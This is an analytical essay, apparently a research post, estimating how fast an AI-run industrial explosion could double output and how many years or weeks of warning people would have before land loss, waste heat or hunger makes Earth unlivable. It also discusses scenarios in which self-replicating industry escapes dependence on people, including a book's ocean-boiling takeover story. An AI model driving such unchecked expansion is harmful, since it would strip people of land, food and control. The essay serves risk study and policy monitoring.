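Production could speed up before robots are good enough to replace human workers. In the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes, AI directs those workers. They might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow what they do and advise each of them in real time. The AI would also coordinate whole building sites and revise plans as work went on.

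Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect by multiplying three gains. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management might triple firms' output, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. The number of manual workers might double as AI takes over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to "about 10X".

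The factor of three for management is doubtful. Binder's assumption about how far AI managers could close the gap between average factories and the best ones implies a gain of only about 15%. With 15% instead of 200%, the three gains multiply to a factor of between four and five.

Equipment also limits output. Twice as many people, each working twice as fast, will not get four times as much steel from the same furnace. In Binder's tables, running all equipment every hour of the year roughly doubles the growth rate, which suggests that existing machines could produce about twice as much. A tenfold rise would then need five times as much equipment, or a little over two doublings. This stage is better described as a quick rise to about twice today's output, followed by growth at whatever speed people can build machines under AI direction.

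Human crews directed by AI could build smelters, machine-tool plants and power stations while robots were still clumsy. Part of Binder's four to five years might then pass before robots could do everything, so the build-up after full automation could still be shorter.

### Robots from car plants

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a post on the website of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd estimates how fast companies could make humanoid robots once there was demand for them. In the Second World War, carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years. The world now makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kilograms each. If car plants switched to 80-kilogram robots and produced half as much by weight, they could be making nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.

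If carmakers couldn't convert their plants, Todd expects the expansion to take much longer. Getting from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 doublings, or 17 years if production doubles annually, as Tesla's car production often did. Starting from the 2026 level of about 50,000 a year, it takes a little over 14 doublings. Todd also guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

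The calculation by weight is crude. Most of a car's weight is in its body, frame and engine, whereas a robot consists largely of motors, gears and sensors, which come from much smaller industries. Todd acknowledges that a single component, such as a particular type of sensor, could limit production. But an industrial explosion would at first need far fewer than a billion robots a year. At 2% of Todd's figure, car plants could make Binder's 20 million robots in little more than a year.

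Price would not be much of an obstacle either. In the solar industry, costs have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of production. If robots followed the same pattern, ten doublings would cut their price from about \$100,000 to about \$10,000, a third of the price Binder assumes.

### Data centres and chip plants

Every robot needs a computer to control it, and so does every automated office job. In Binder's tables, this equipment pays for itself extremely quickly. For the \$425,000 server that replaces about 130 workers, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a payback time of about a week. (At the \$30 an hour that Binder uses for manual workers, it would be nearly three weeks.)

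That is how long a server takes to save its owner as much in wages as it cost, not how long it takes to make another server. Developers often need two or three years to complete a large data centre, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, which counts hundreds of planned sites that would each draw more than 300 megawatts. Electricity companies have never had to connect such large customers so quickly, and both equipment and skilled workers are scarce.

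A leading chip plant takes even longer to build, at two to four years. It costs \$10 billion to \$25 billion, most of which goes on hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. The most critical are the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and it makes only dozens a year. Each weighs 180 tonnes and costs about \$300 million. Assembling one takes four to five months, and setting it up in the chip plant takes several more.

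After a plant for the most advanced chips is finished, engineers have usually needed one to two years to get it producing good chips. A silicon wafer passes through thousands of steps over about 90 days, and a small change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers, find out which chips fail, adjust the process and try again. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but the wafers would still take time to process.

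According to a pessimistic estimate from inside the industry, growth in advanced chip capacity would rise only from 14% a year to 17 or 18% if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots helped. The doubling time would fall from just over five years to a little over four. Robots would contribute little because chip plants already run almost without people, apart from maintenance. But the estimate covers only the next two to three years and more or less takes ASML's output as given.

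Whether slow chip plants would delay everything else depends on how much computing a worker's job requires. Binder estimates that one server with eight chips could do the work of 130 people. At that rate, about 10 million chips could replace all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, and Nvidia already sells millions of chips a year. But Binder's figure is based on Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At the top of Carlsmith's range, replacing the same workers would take a hundred times as many chips, about a billion, and chip plants would delay the whole build-up for years. Binder agrees that very inefficient AI could greatly slow growth, but doesn't expect this to last, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

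### Starting more plants at once

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that chip-making could well be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder replied that chip plants are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". The reader was not convinced that extra spending could expand such a complex industry so much, and thought a chip shortage might appear by the fourth doubling, if not the first.

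Under Binder's remedy, if a plant takes three years to build and the number of working plants has to double every year, builders must start eight plants now for every one they would start if construction were instant. Seven plants would be under construction for each one in operation. Most of the seven would be at an early stage, so if materials arrive at each site at an even pace, the unfinished plants would contain about 2.4 times as much material as the working ones.

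That is expensive, but not impossible for an industry that makes up a few percent of the economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes separate delays for each industry, with extra time for chip plants and mines to reach full production, and still gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or one doubling in about twelve months. It assumes that robot crews build as fast as anyone has ever built and that nobody waits for permits.

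Long lead times slow the start of an automated economy's growth, but they need not slow an economy that has been growing for years. No matter how many plants builders begin on the first day, the only new plants to open in the first three years are those that were already under construction.

Suppliers make the delay longer. Eight times as many chip plants need eight times as many lithography machines, so ASML and the companies that grind its mirrors and lenses would first have to enlarge their factories. If three companies in a chain each take a year to expand, and each waits until its customer places an order, the chip plant gets its machines three years late. A planner could avoid most of this delay by ordering everything at once, but companies that don't trust the forecasts would wait for orders before expanding.

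Customers now wait years for a large power transformer, although making one takes about three months. Binder leaves out the waiting time, which is reasonable for an economy where transformer factories have caught up with demand. During the build-up, the factories would still be behind, so these waits would slow growth.

Binder says he has not investigated chip-making in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of his larger industry groups. Another commenter suggested that factories could rely on older chips, which don't need ASML's most advanced machines. Older chips might be enough for motors and sensors, but AI models run on advanced chips, and running them on older ones would use much more electricity.

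### Mines

Critics of Forethought's note made the same objection about mines. It usually takes more than a decade to get from the first exploration to a finding that a mine would be worth building. Planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction and the start of production take 2.6. A co-author of the note replied that industry could double faster than every three years even if mines took three years to build. Robots could double every year while miners opened enough new mines to increase output eightfold every three years. Mines cost much less than the rest of industry, so this would take only a modest share of the robots' work.

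The reply works for construction but not for exploration. Builders can put eight chip plants on eight empty fields, but eight copper mines need eight deposits, which geologists have to find first. Miners could start with known deposits, but if industry keeps using copper as it does now, those would last for little more than one doubling of the economy. By then, geologists would need to have found many more, or engineers would need to have replaced much of the copper with aluminium. AI might speed up the search, but it would still need drill samples.

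The critics also asked who would pay for mines if interest rates soared. When money invested in factories doubles every year, a dollar tied up for three years in an unfinished mine has to return eight dollars. Mines would be worth building only if metal prices were very high, and a shortage would raise them to that level. Metals would therefore probably be expensive early in the build-up, which would push manufacturers towards scrap, substitutes and lighter machines.

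### How long to allow, and what to watch

For the second step of the procedure, it is reasonable to allow four to seven years from full automation to the first doubling of energy output, and another two to three years for the second doubling. The low end is Binder's central case. The high end allows for low savings, one-year construction lags, or a slow start in chip plants and mines. The build-up would take a few more years if AI needs far more computing than the human brain, or if companies wait for firm orders before they expand. If AI-directed workers have already built much of the new industry by the time robots can do everything, two to three years may be enough for the first doubling.

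Most of this time would pass before the notice point, unless someone sets that point very low. Two doublings would raise human energy use only from about 0.01% to 0.04% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The build-up therefore postpones the danger more than it lengthens the warning. It does give an attentive government several years in which production statistics would already look strange:

| What to measure | Now | During the build-up |
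|---|---|---|
| Machinery's share of American output | About 1% | Rises several-fold within a few years |
| Doubling time of factory robots in use | 8 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Growth of advanced chip capacity | 14% a year | 50 to 100% a year |
| Time to build a large factory | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 months |
| Growth of electricity output | A few percent a year | About 17% a year on average |

Demand for machinery and metals would rise first and demand for electricity last, so machine tool orders would give an earlier signal than power statistics. Who buys the robots matters as much as how many are sold. Humanoid shipments could triple again in 2027, but that would not be a sign of self-replicating industry if the robots went to theme parks. A much smaller number sold to machine shops, foundries and robot factories would be stronger evidence, especially if those plants were expanding while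 employing fewer people.

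## When expansion would make Earth unlivable

The third step is to find the point at which Earth becomes unlivable. Power is the most convenient measure, because solar panels take up land in proportion to the power they supply and nearly all power ends up as heat. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Averaged over the year, that is 19 TW, or roughly 20 TW.

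Solar panels compete with farms for land. Nuclear plants need little land, but they heat the planet. Counted in doublings from 20 TW, the limits are:

| What happens | Power | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover half the cropland, if industry takes cropland first | 320 TW | 4.0 |
| The same, if industry takes all kinds of land evenly | 2,600 TW | 7.0 |
| Nuclear heat warms the land by 10 °C | About 3,700 TW | 7.5 |
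| Solar panels cover half the cropland, if industry takes cropland last | 4,900 TW | 7.9 |
| Nuclear heat eventually warms the whole planet by 10 °C | 6,100 TW | 8.3 |
| Nuclear heat warms the whole planet by 10 °C while power doubles every year | 29,000 TW | 10.5 |
| The oceans boil away while power doubles every year | 80 million TW | 22 |

If panels replace crops early, hunger comes long before the heat limits. Otherwise, the food limits and the earlier heat limits all arrive between seven and a little over eight doublings, so errors in the inputs could change their order.

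The starting point is also uncertain. Most of today's 20 TW comes from fuel, and according to the Energy Institute's review, two-thirds of the energy supply escapes as waste heat. An all-electric economy might do the same work with about 7 TW. Starting from 7 TW, every limit is one and a half doublings further away, though the power levels in the table stay the same.

### Land and food

Binder's solar film delivers 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place. At that rate, generating today's 20 TW would take 500,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Spain and about 0.3% of the world's land. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land would yield about 6,000 TW, which is 300 times today's power, or 8.2 doublings. Losses would reduce that to about 4,000 TW, or 7.6 doublings from today.

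People would run short of food before then. How long before depends on which land industry takes first. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes the areas, which leave out Antarctica. The first two columns of figures below come from FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), and the last one multiplies each area by 40 watts per square metre:

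| Land | Area (million km²) | Share | Power if panels covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 16 | 12% | 640 TW |
| Pasture and meadow | 32 | 25% | 1,280 TW |
| Forest | 40.5 | 31% | 1,620 TW |
| Desert, ice, towns and other land | 41.5 | 32% | 1,660 TW |

Suppose most people can no longer get enough food once half the cropland is gone. If industry takes cropland first, it reaches that point after four doublings, at 320 TW, with panels on 6% of the world's land. If it takes every kind of land in proportion, it does so after seven. If it fills deserts first, then forests, then pasture, it needs no pasture until 7.4 doublings from now and no cropland until 7.8. It then takes half the cropland almost at once, and at one doubling a year it would take the other half in about a month.

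The order in which industry takes land changes the estimate by nearly four doublings, more than any other uncertainty about land. Industry might start with cropland, which is flat, already cleared and close to roads, or with deserts, which have more sun and fewer owners to buy out. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, industry takes cropland early because the land is worth more for solar panels than for crops.

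The threshold of losing half the cropland is a guess. Much of the world's harvest feeds animals, so people could eat from less land if they ate less meat. FAO also reports that cropland per person fell from 0.24 to 0.19 hectares between 2001 and 2023, while the value of what a hectare produced rose by more than 60%. But farmers had 22 years to adjust to that fall of about a fifth, and they have little good land in reserve. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports that poor management has degraded more than 1.6 billion hectares, most of it farmland. If losing a quarter of the cropland would be enough, and cropland goes first, the limit comes at three doublings instead of four. The exact threshold hardly changes the timing if cropland goes last.

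Forty watts per square metre is generous for most farmland, which gets less sun than a desert. If panels delivered half as much, industry would reach every land limit one doubling sooner. The same would happen if mines, factories and roads took up as much ground as the panels. Floating panels would delay those limits. The sea covers 71% of the planet, and at 40 watts per square metre it could supply about 14,000 TW, or 9.5 doublings, before industry needed any land. However, the panels would block light from the marine life below, and nobody has built floating solar farms that could survive on the open ocean at anything like that scale.

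People could survive the loss of their cropland if factories made food from electricity. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, so eight billion people need 0.8 TW. At 10% efficiency, feeding everyone would take 8 TW, a small fraction of what the panels on the lost cropland would produce. Such factories don't exist on that scale, and someone would have to want them built. The food limit is therefore the point at which people would depend on industry, and on whoever or whatever controlled it, for food.

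### Heat from nuclear power

Nuclear fission would let industry run without covering land with solar panels, and so would fusion if engineers could make it work, but both would still produce waste heat. Almost all the energy that drives a motor, a computer or a smelter eventually turns into heat, which warms Earth even if nobody emits carbon dioxide.

Calculating the eventual warming takes two divisions:

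heating = power / Earth's surface area

eventual warming = heating / feedback parameter

Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so 6,000 TW amounts to 11.8 watts per square metre. A reasonable value for the feedback parameter, the extra heat Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming, is 1.2 watts per square metre per degree. This corresponds to about 3 °C of warming when carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Dividing 11.8 by 1.2 gives 9.8 °C of warming. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) gives a range of 1.9 to 4.5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which means 6,000 TW would cause between 6 and 14 °C of warming. This uncertainty moves the 10 °C limit by little more than half a doubling of industry either way.

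Waste heat currently warms Earth very little. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Waste heat would have to double about six times to match the effect of those gases.

Balbi and Lingam wanted to know how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants kept using more energy. Their formula compares waste heat with the sunlight a planet absorbs, which for Earth is about 238 watts per square metre:

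warming / 288 = (1 + heating / 238)^¼ − 1

Here 288 is Earth's average temperature in kelvins. For 6,000 TW the formula gives only 3.5 °C, about a third of the figure above, because it holds the atmosphere and the ice fixed. On the real Earth, warmer air would hold more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice would expose darker ground. Balbi and Lingam say that their formula probably underestimates the warming.

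They use two thresholds. Based on food-web models, extinctions could cascade around the world at 6 °C of rapid warming. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans to space. They find that at 1% growth a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. By their formula, Earth would reach 6 °C about 14 doublings after 1800, and nearly five of those have already happened. The other nine would take more than 600 years at 1% growth, but only nine years at one doubling a year.

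In a similar calculation with faster growth, the physicist Thomas Murphy (2022, *Limits to economic growth*) assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. Earth's average surface temperature would then reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. His equation implies a power of about 260,000 TW by that time, 13.7 doublings from today.

Murphy doesn't expect this to happen. He offers it as proof that growth has to stop, and thinks growth will stop much sooner because it has depended on fossil fuels and a rising population. Both are good reasons to doubt that the past trend will continue for centuries, but they apply less to an industry that builds its own workers and runs on sunlight or fusion.

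### How much heat people can survive

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through skin that is no warmer than about 35 °C. In hot weather, sweating removes most of it. The best measure of whether sweating can still cool someone is the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air. The wet-bulb temperature is far below the ordinary air temperature when the air is dry and equal to it when the air is saturated.

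Sherwood and Huber argued that nobody can survive long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C, even naked and soaked, in shade and strong wind. The highest in their data was about 31 °C. In their climate model, peak wet-bulb temperatures rose by about 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the poles. Wet-bulb temperatures would first pass 35 °C in some places after about 7 °C of warming. After 11 to 12 °C, those places would include the homes of most of the world's people.

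Later work found that the human limit is lower. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) draws on laboratory tests of healthy young adults who were barely moving. In humid air, their core temperatures kept rising once the wet-bulb temperature reached about 30.6 °C. With that limit, 2.7 billion people would face at least a week's worth of dangerous daytime hours each year in a world 4 °C warmer than before industrialisation. People in Al Hudaydah, Yemen, would face about 2,400 such hours a year, or 301 eight-hour days.

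A Canadian team checked whether those tests, which last a few hours, predict what happens over a day. According to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*, 12 volunteers returned to the laboratory to spend nine hours at 42 °C and 57% humidity, just above their estimated limits. Their core temperatures kept rising, and many couldn't finish. Harvard Magazine's *Why Heat Waves Make You Miserable* reports that the team projects people would get heat stroke after around ten hours, on average, at about the same temperature and 70% humidity.

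No single number describes the limit in every climate. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, used a computer model of the body and found that people at minimal activity could cope for six hours with 34 °C at 95% humidity or 50 °C at 5%. A recent review, *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, recommends considering dangerous combinations of heat, humidity, wind, clothing and activity. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* notes that newer climate models project occasional wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C in the Persian Gulf and South Asia after only 3 to 4 °C of warming.

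The laboratory limit is 4.4 °C lower than the theoretical one. At 0.75 °C per degree of global warming, that difference corresponds to about 6 °C of warming, so most people would face dangerous heat after roughly 6 °C instead of 11 to 12 °C. This is a difference of only one doubling, because nuclear heat would eventually cause 6 °C of warming after 7.5 doublings and 11.5 °C after 8.5.

People can go indoors on dangerously hot days, so a place that has some of them may still be livable. Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning would save most of humanity, because they thought billions of people couldn't afford it and because it wouldn't protect most livestock or people who work outside. The objection about cost is weak in a world with hundreds of times today's power, and robots could do the outdoor work. But crops and animals would still be outdoors, and a power cut could kill a city's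 residents. A threshold of 10 °C allows for some air conditioning without assuming that everybody has it all the time.

### How much the oceans would delay

Water takes a long time to warm, so a fast-growing industry could pass 6,000 TW well before the planet had warmed by 10 °C. The simplest way to estimate the delay is a one-box model, which treats Earth as a single box of water that warms evenly. Whatever heat the box doesn't radiate to space goes into warming it:

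heating = feedback parameter × warming + heat capacity × rate of warming

If heating grows exponentially at the rate *g*, warming soon grows at the same rate, so the rate of warming is *g* times the warming. Rearranging gives

warming = heating / (feedback parameter + heat capacity × *g*)

Wind and waves keep roughly the top 70 metres of the ocean well mixed. Heating that layer by 1 °C takes about 6.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface for a year. If power doubles every year, *g* is 0.69, and 10 °C of warming requires 10 × (1.2 + 6.4 × 0.69), or about 56 watts per square metre, which is 29,000 TW over Earth's whole surface.

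| Doubling time | Power when warming reaches 10 °C | Delay in doublings | Delay in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 6,900 TW | 0.2 | 5 years |
| 1 year | 29,000 TW | 2.2 | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | 52,000 TW | 3.1 | 18 months |
| 16 days | 530,000 TW | 6.4 | 3.4 months |

When industry grows faster, the ocean delays unlivable conditions by more doublings, but each doubling is shorter, so the delay lasts less time. If the ocean's mixed layer were 50 metres deep, the delay would be about half a doubling shorter, and if it were 100 metres deep, about half a doubling longer.

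Stopping growth at 29,000 TW would not save people, because the planet would continue to warm towards 47 °C above today if power stayed at that level. The simple formula probably underestimates the warming at such temperatures. Switching the plants off would help, since the warm layer would lose most of its extra heat within a decade.

The one-box model understates the warming people would face, because it mixes all the heat into the sea. Most industry would be on land, which stores little heat. To check their own formula, Balbi and Lingam cite a climate simulation in which 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat in the United States and western Europe warmed those regions by 0.44 to 0.54 °C, or about 0.4 °C for each watt per square metre. If that ratio held over all land, a rough estimate is that 25 watts per square metre would warm it by 10 °C. Industry would release that much heat, about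 3,700 TW, after 7.5 doublings.

This extrapolates twentyfold from the simulation, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling. It also suggests that people shouldn't count on the ocean to delay the warming. With yearly doublings, the land would warm almost as fast as the heating grew. With 16-day doublings, the air above the land would take some time to heat, which adds one or two doublings and puts the limit at about nine. The one-box model implies a limit of 14.7 doublings for that case, but by then industry would be releasing more than four times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the sun, most of it where people live. If industry put its power stations at sea, the limit would be closer to the one-box result.

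### Heat from solar panels

A solar panel doesn't release new energy. The sunlight it turns into electricity would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, and the panel only moves that heat to wherever people or machines use the power. Panels heat the planet mainly because they are dark and absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam express this as

extra heating = sunlight × share of surface covered × (old reflectivity − panel reflectivity)

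They conclude that solar power heats a planet at most about 30% as much as nuclear power. But they count all the sunlight the panels absorb as power, and Binder's panels deliver only about a fifth of that as electricity. The 30% is also based on the reflectivity of the whole Earth, much of which is due to clouds that panels would leave in place.

A solar farm's heating effect is better estimated by comparing its panels with the ground they cover. Suppose panels reflect 10% of the light that reaches them, forest 15%, crops and grass 20%, and desert sand 35%. In a place with 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 10 watts more than forest would, 20 more than crops and 50 more than sand, and delivers 40 watts of electricity. A solar farm in a desert could therefore heat the planet slightly more than a nuclear industry with the same output, and one on cropland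 could heat it about half as much as the nuclear industry.

With those values, and with all of FAO's "other land" counted as desert, panels on every kind of land would absorb about 3,400 TW of extra heat. This would eventually warm Earth by 5 to 6 °C, which is dangerous but below 10 °C, and the panels would already have replaced all farms. So if industry runs on solar power from land, people would lose their food supply before the heat became lethal. Balbi and Lingam note that local effects would vary, since solar farms warm some places and cool others.

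### Carbon dioxide

Fossil fuels still supply 86% of the world's energy, according to the Energy Institute, and energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. If industry kept burning them as it grew, its total emissions over *n* doublings would be

emissions = present yearly emissions × doubling time × (2^*n* − 1) / 0.69

The doubling time appears in this formula because carbon dioxide accumulates. An industry that grows quickly spends less time at each size, so it has emitted less by the time it reaches any given level of power. With yearly doublings, five doublings would add about 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists usually expect around 0.45 °C of warming per thousand billion tonnes, so this would warm Earth by about 0.7 °C. With a doubling time of 30 years, the same expansion would emit 30 times as much, if there were enough fuel.

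By Binder's figures, reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. If industry doubled every year, it would burn all of it in a little over six years, and the carbon dioxide would warm Earth by about 1.7 °C. Deposits that aren't yet profitable to extract contain several times more carbon. Sherwood and Huber cite an estimate that burning all available fossil fuels could raise carbon dioxide by 2.75 doublings, which could eventually cause 12 °C of warming if the climate is very sensitive.

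Emissions are therefore unlikely to be the first limit for a fast-growing industry, though they would make the other limits arrive sooner. Waste heat stops when the plants shut down, but much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

### Water and poisons

According to Down To Earth, farms take 72% of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers, leaving 28% for industry and homes. If that 28% grew as fast as industry, it would equal all of today's withdrawals after 1.8 doublings, which is sooner than industry would reach any other limit considered here.

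But industry can use less water, or desalinate seawater, which takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, and desalinating that much would take about 1.4 TW, or 7% of today's energy use. Pumping it inland would take more. An industry with hundreds of terawatts could supply itself and every farm, so water would become scarce for people only if industry took it from rivers because that was cheaper.

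Cooling could use the most water. Many power stations shed heat by evaporating water, which carries off about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram. Removing 300 TW of heat this way would use as much fresh water as people now withdraw for all purposes, and industry would reach 300 TW after about four doublings. At 6,000 TW, cooling would need about twice the flow of all the world's rivers. Long before that, power stations would have to use seawater or air, as the coolers in Binder's design for solar farms do.

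Toxic pollution is the hardest limit to estimate, because it depends on what industry releases as well as its size. If factories emitted as much per unit of energy as they do now, five doublings would multiply their pollution by 32. Filters and sealed processes could prevent most of this. Today's factories have them largely because people who breathe the air can complain, sue and vote. An industry that didn't depend on people would have less reason to install them.

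Lead is one poison for which a rough estimate is possible. Binder's solar film contains about 1.6 grams of it per square metre, in the layers that absorb light. If all the lead from one generation of film leaked into the top ten centimetres of soil, it would add around 12 milligrams per kilogram, about as much as many soils contain naturally. The film lasts a year, so decades of leaking panels could badly contaminate the land beneath them. With fast doublings, however, panels would cover the fields long before that, so lead from the film would not be the first limit. But smelters and chemical plants release many other poisons, some of which could make particular regions unlivable after only a few doublings.

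### Would the oceans boil?

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI sometimes say that it could "boil the oceans". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In a scenario from their book, as summarised by The Spectator, small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, the oceans boil, and anyone still alive dies.

The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram from 4 to 100 °C takes about 0.4 megajoules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3. Boiling away all the oceans would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, which would take more than 900 years to supply that much energy, even if no heat escaped to space.

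Solar power on Earth's surface could not boil the sea in any ordinary sense. If panels covered the whole planet and reflected nothing, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 27 °C of warming, for an average surface temperature of about 42 °C. Feedbacks would add to that warming and might start the slow loss of water to space that Balbi and Lingam describe.

Fusion could in principle supply the 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules needed, since the heavy hydrogen in seawater could release thousands of times that much. Under exponential growth, the total energy industry has released equals its current power divided by its growth rate. With yearly doublings, the total would reach 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules when power reached about 80 million TW, 22 doublings from today. Even by the one-box estimate, warming would have reached 10 °C over 11 years before then.

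If the generators doubled every hour, as in the book, they would boil the oceans away after about 35 doublings from today's power. The air over land would have warmed by 10 °C after about 17 doublings, roughly 18 hours before the oceans were gone.

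## Calculating the warning time

The fourth step is to count the doublings and convert them into time. Suppose people notice the expansion when automated industry covers 1% of the world's land, which is 1.3 million square kilometres by FAO's figures, or about the area of Peru. Suppose also that industry expands onto farmland first, and that Earth becomes unlivable when industry covers 35% of the land, roughly the share farmers now use for crops and pasture. Growing from 1% to 35% takes log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1 doublings.

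| Doubling time | Warning time | What would grow this fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 years | Today's industry run by robots, with people consuming half the output |
| 17 months | 7.3 years | The same industry on today's solar panels, reinvesting everything |
| 1 year | 5.1 years | The same industry on today's mix of energy, reinvesting everything |
| 6 months | 2.6 years | Factories redesigned for fast copying |
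| 16 days | 12 weeks | Short-lived solar farms with long power lines, if all other machines keep up |
| 10 days | 7 weeks | The same farms, with the power used on site |
| 3 days | 2 weeks | Nanotechnology that does everything locally |

The warning time is years in the first four rows and weeks in the last three. There is little in between because estimates based on existing industry differ so much from those based on energy requirements alone.

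The five-year estimate is probably a little too short. Solar farms on 1% of the land would supply about 52 TW, 2.6 times what the world uses now. That is 1.4 doublings from today, so the notice point would fall during the second doubling, which is likely to take two to three years. The rest of that doubling would take more than a year instead of seven months, so the warning would be about six years.

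The rows in weeks apply only if the industry is already growing that fast when people notice it. If it reached that speed later, the warning would be longer.

### Other notice points and limits

People might notice the expansion when it covers 0.1% of the land, an area the size of Greece. But solar farms on that much land would supply only about 5 TW, a quarter of the world's present energy use, so people could easily mistake them for a successful switch to clean power. If industry grew mostly in deserts, or in countries that publish few statistics, people might not notice until it covered 5% of the land.

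Half the cropland is gone when industry covers 6% of all land if it takes cropland first, and 94% if it takes cropland last. The table gives the number of doublings for each combination, which is also the warning in years if industry doubles once a year:

| Notice point | Unlivable at 6% | Unlivable at 35% | Unlivable at 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of land | 5.9 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% of land | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
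| 5% of land | 0.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

In the worst case, where industry takes the best cropland first and people react late, they would have about three months of warning even if industry doubled only once a year.

A nuclear-powered industry would take up little land, so people would have to notice it by its power use or heat. If they noticed it at 52 TW, as in the main case, the land would be 10 °C warmer about six doublings later.

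The estimates of doubling time range from three days to two years, a factor of more than 200, and the warning time varies by the same factor. The end points matter much less, because the warning time grows only with the logarithm of their ratio. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) considers slower growth and calculates that waste heat would warm Earth by 12 °C once people used about 22,000 TW, however long they took to reach that level. That would happen in 2370 if energy use grew by 2% a year, and in about 2120 if it grew by 7%.

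But if we trust only the estimates from existing industry, the doubling time matters less. Raising it from six months to two years lengthens the warning fourfold, from 2.6 years to 10. Lowering the notice point from 5% to 0.1% lengthens the warning threefold, and raising the unlivable point from 6% to 94% lengthens it about two and a half times. The notice point is also the easiest of the three to change, since governments can choose to watch more closely.

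### Losing one region at a time

Industry would spread unevenly over the globe. If it started in one place and filled the land around it, it could fill a country the size of Peru by the time the world as a whole reached the notice point. People living there would have lost their land before the global warning time began.

Countries further away would have longer to prepare, but industry would take over each of them faster. At one doubling a year, it would need a year to grow from 1% of the world's land to 2%. By the time it had 35%, it would be taking another 1%, an area the size of Peru, every 15 days. At one doubling every 16 days, it would take that much every 16 hours at that point.

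Hunger would also spread faster than industry. If the first regions lost to industry were big grain exporters, food prices would rise everywhere, and poor countries that import much of their food would run short while most of the world's farmland was still in use. Most people would therefore be harmed before industry reached the global limit.

### When growth speeds up

The calculations so far assume a constant doubling time, which Binder doesn't expect. His yearly doubling assumes that technology doesn't improve, and he thinks this assumption would fail "within a few doublings", when AI minds vastly outnumbered human ones and were inventing better ways to make things.

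Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed-up from learning curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry gains experience. If robots take half as much work to make, the same number of robots can make twice as many new ones in a year, so their growth rate doubles. There are no trustworthy data on how fast robots get cheaper, so Forethought's note collects figures for other products:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
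|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

These figures are the basis for the note's guess of one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles, but their quality varies. ARK Invest published no raw data, the farming figures measure research spending instead of units produced, and chips are a famous exception. The cost of solar panels falls 20% with each doubling of production, so it halves after about three doublings, which supports a figure in the middle of the range.

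If costs fall smoothly, every doubling is shorter than the one before by the same proportion, and the warning time is the sum of a geometric series:

*r* = 2^(−1/*k*)

warning time = length of first doubling × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *k* is the number of doublings before the growth rate doubles, *n* is the number of doublings between the notice point and the unlivable point, and *r* is the length of each doubling as a share of the previous one. If the first doubling after the notice point takes a year, the results for 5.1 doublings are:

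| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Warning time | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Never doubles | 5.1 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.4 years | 5 months |
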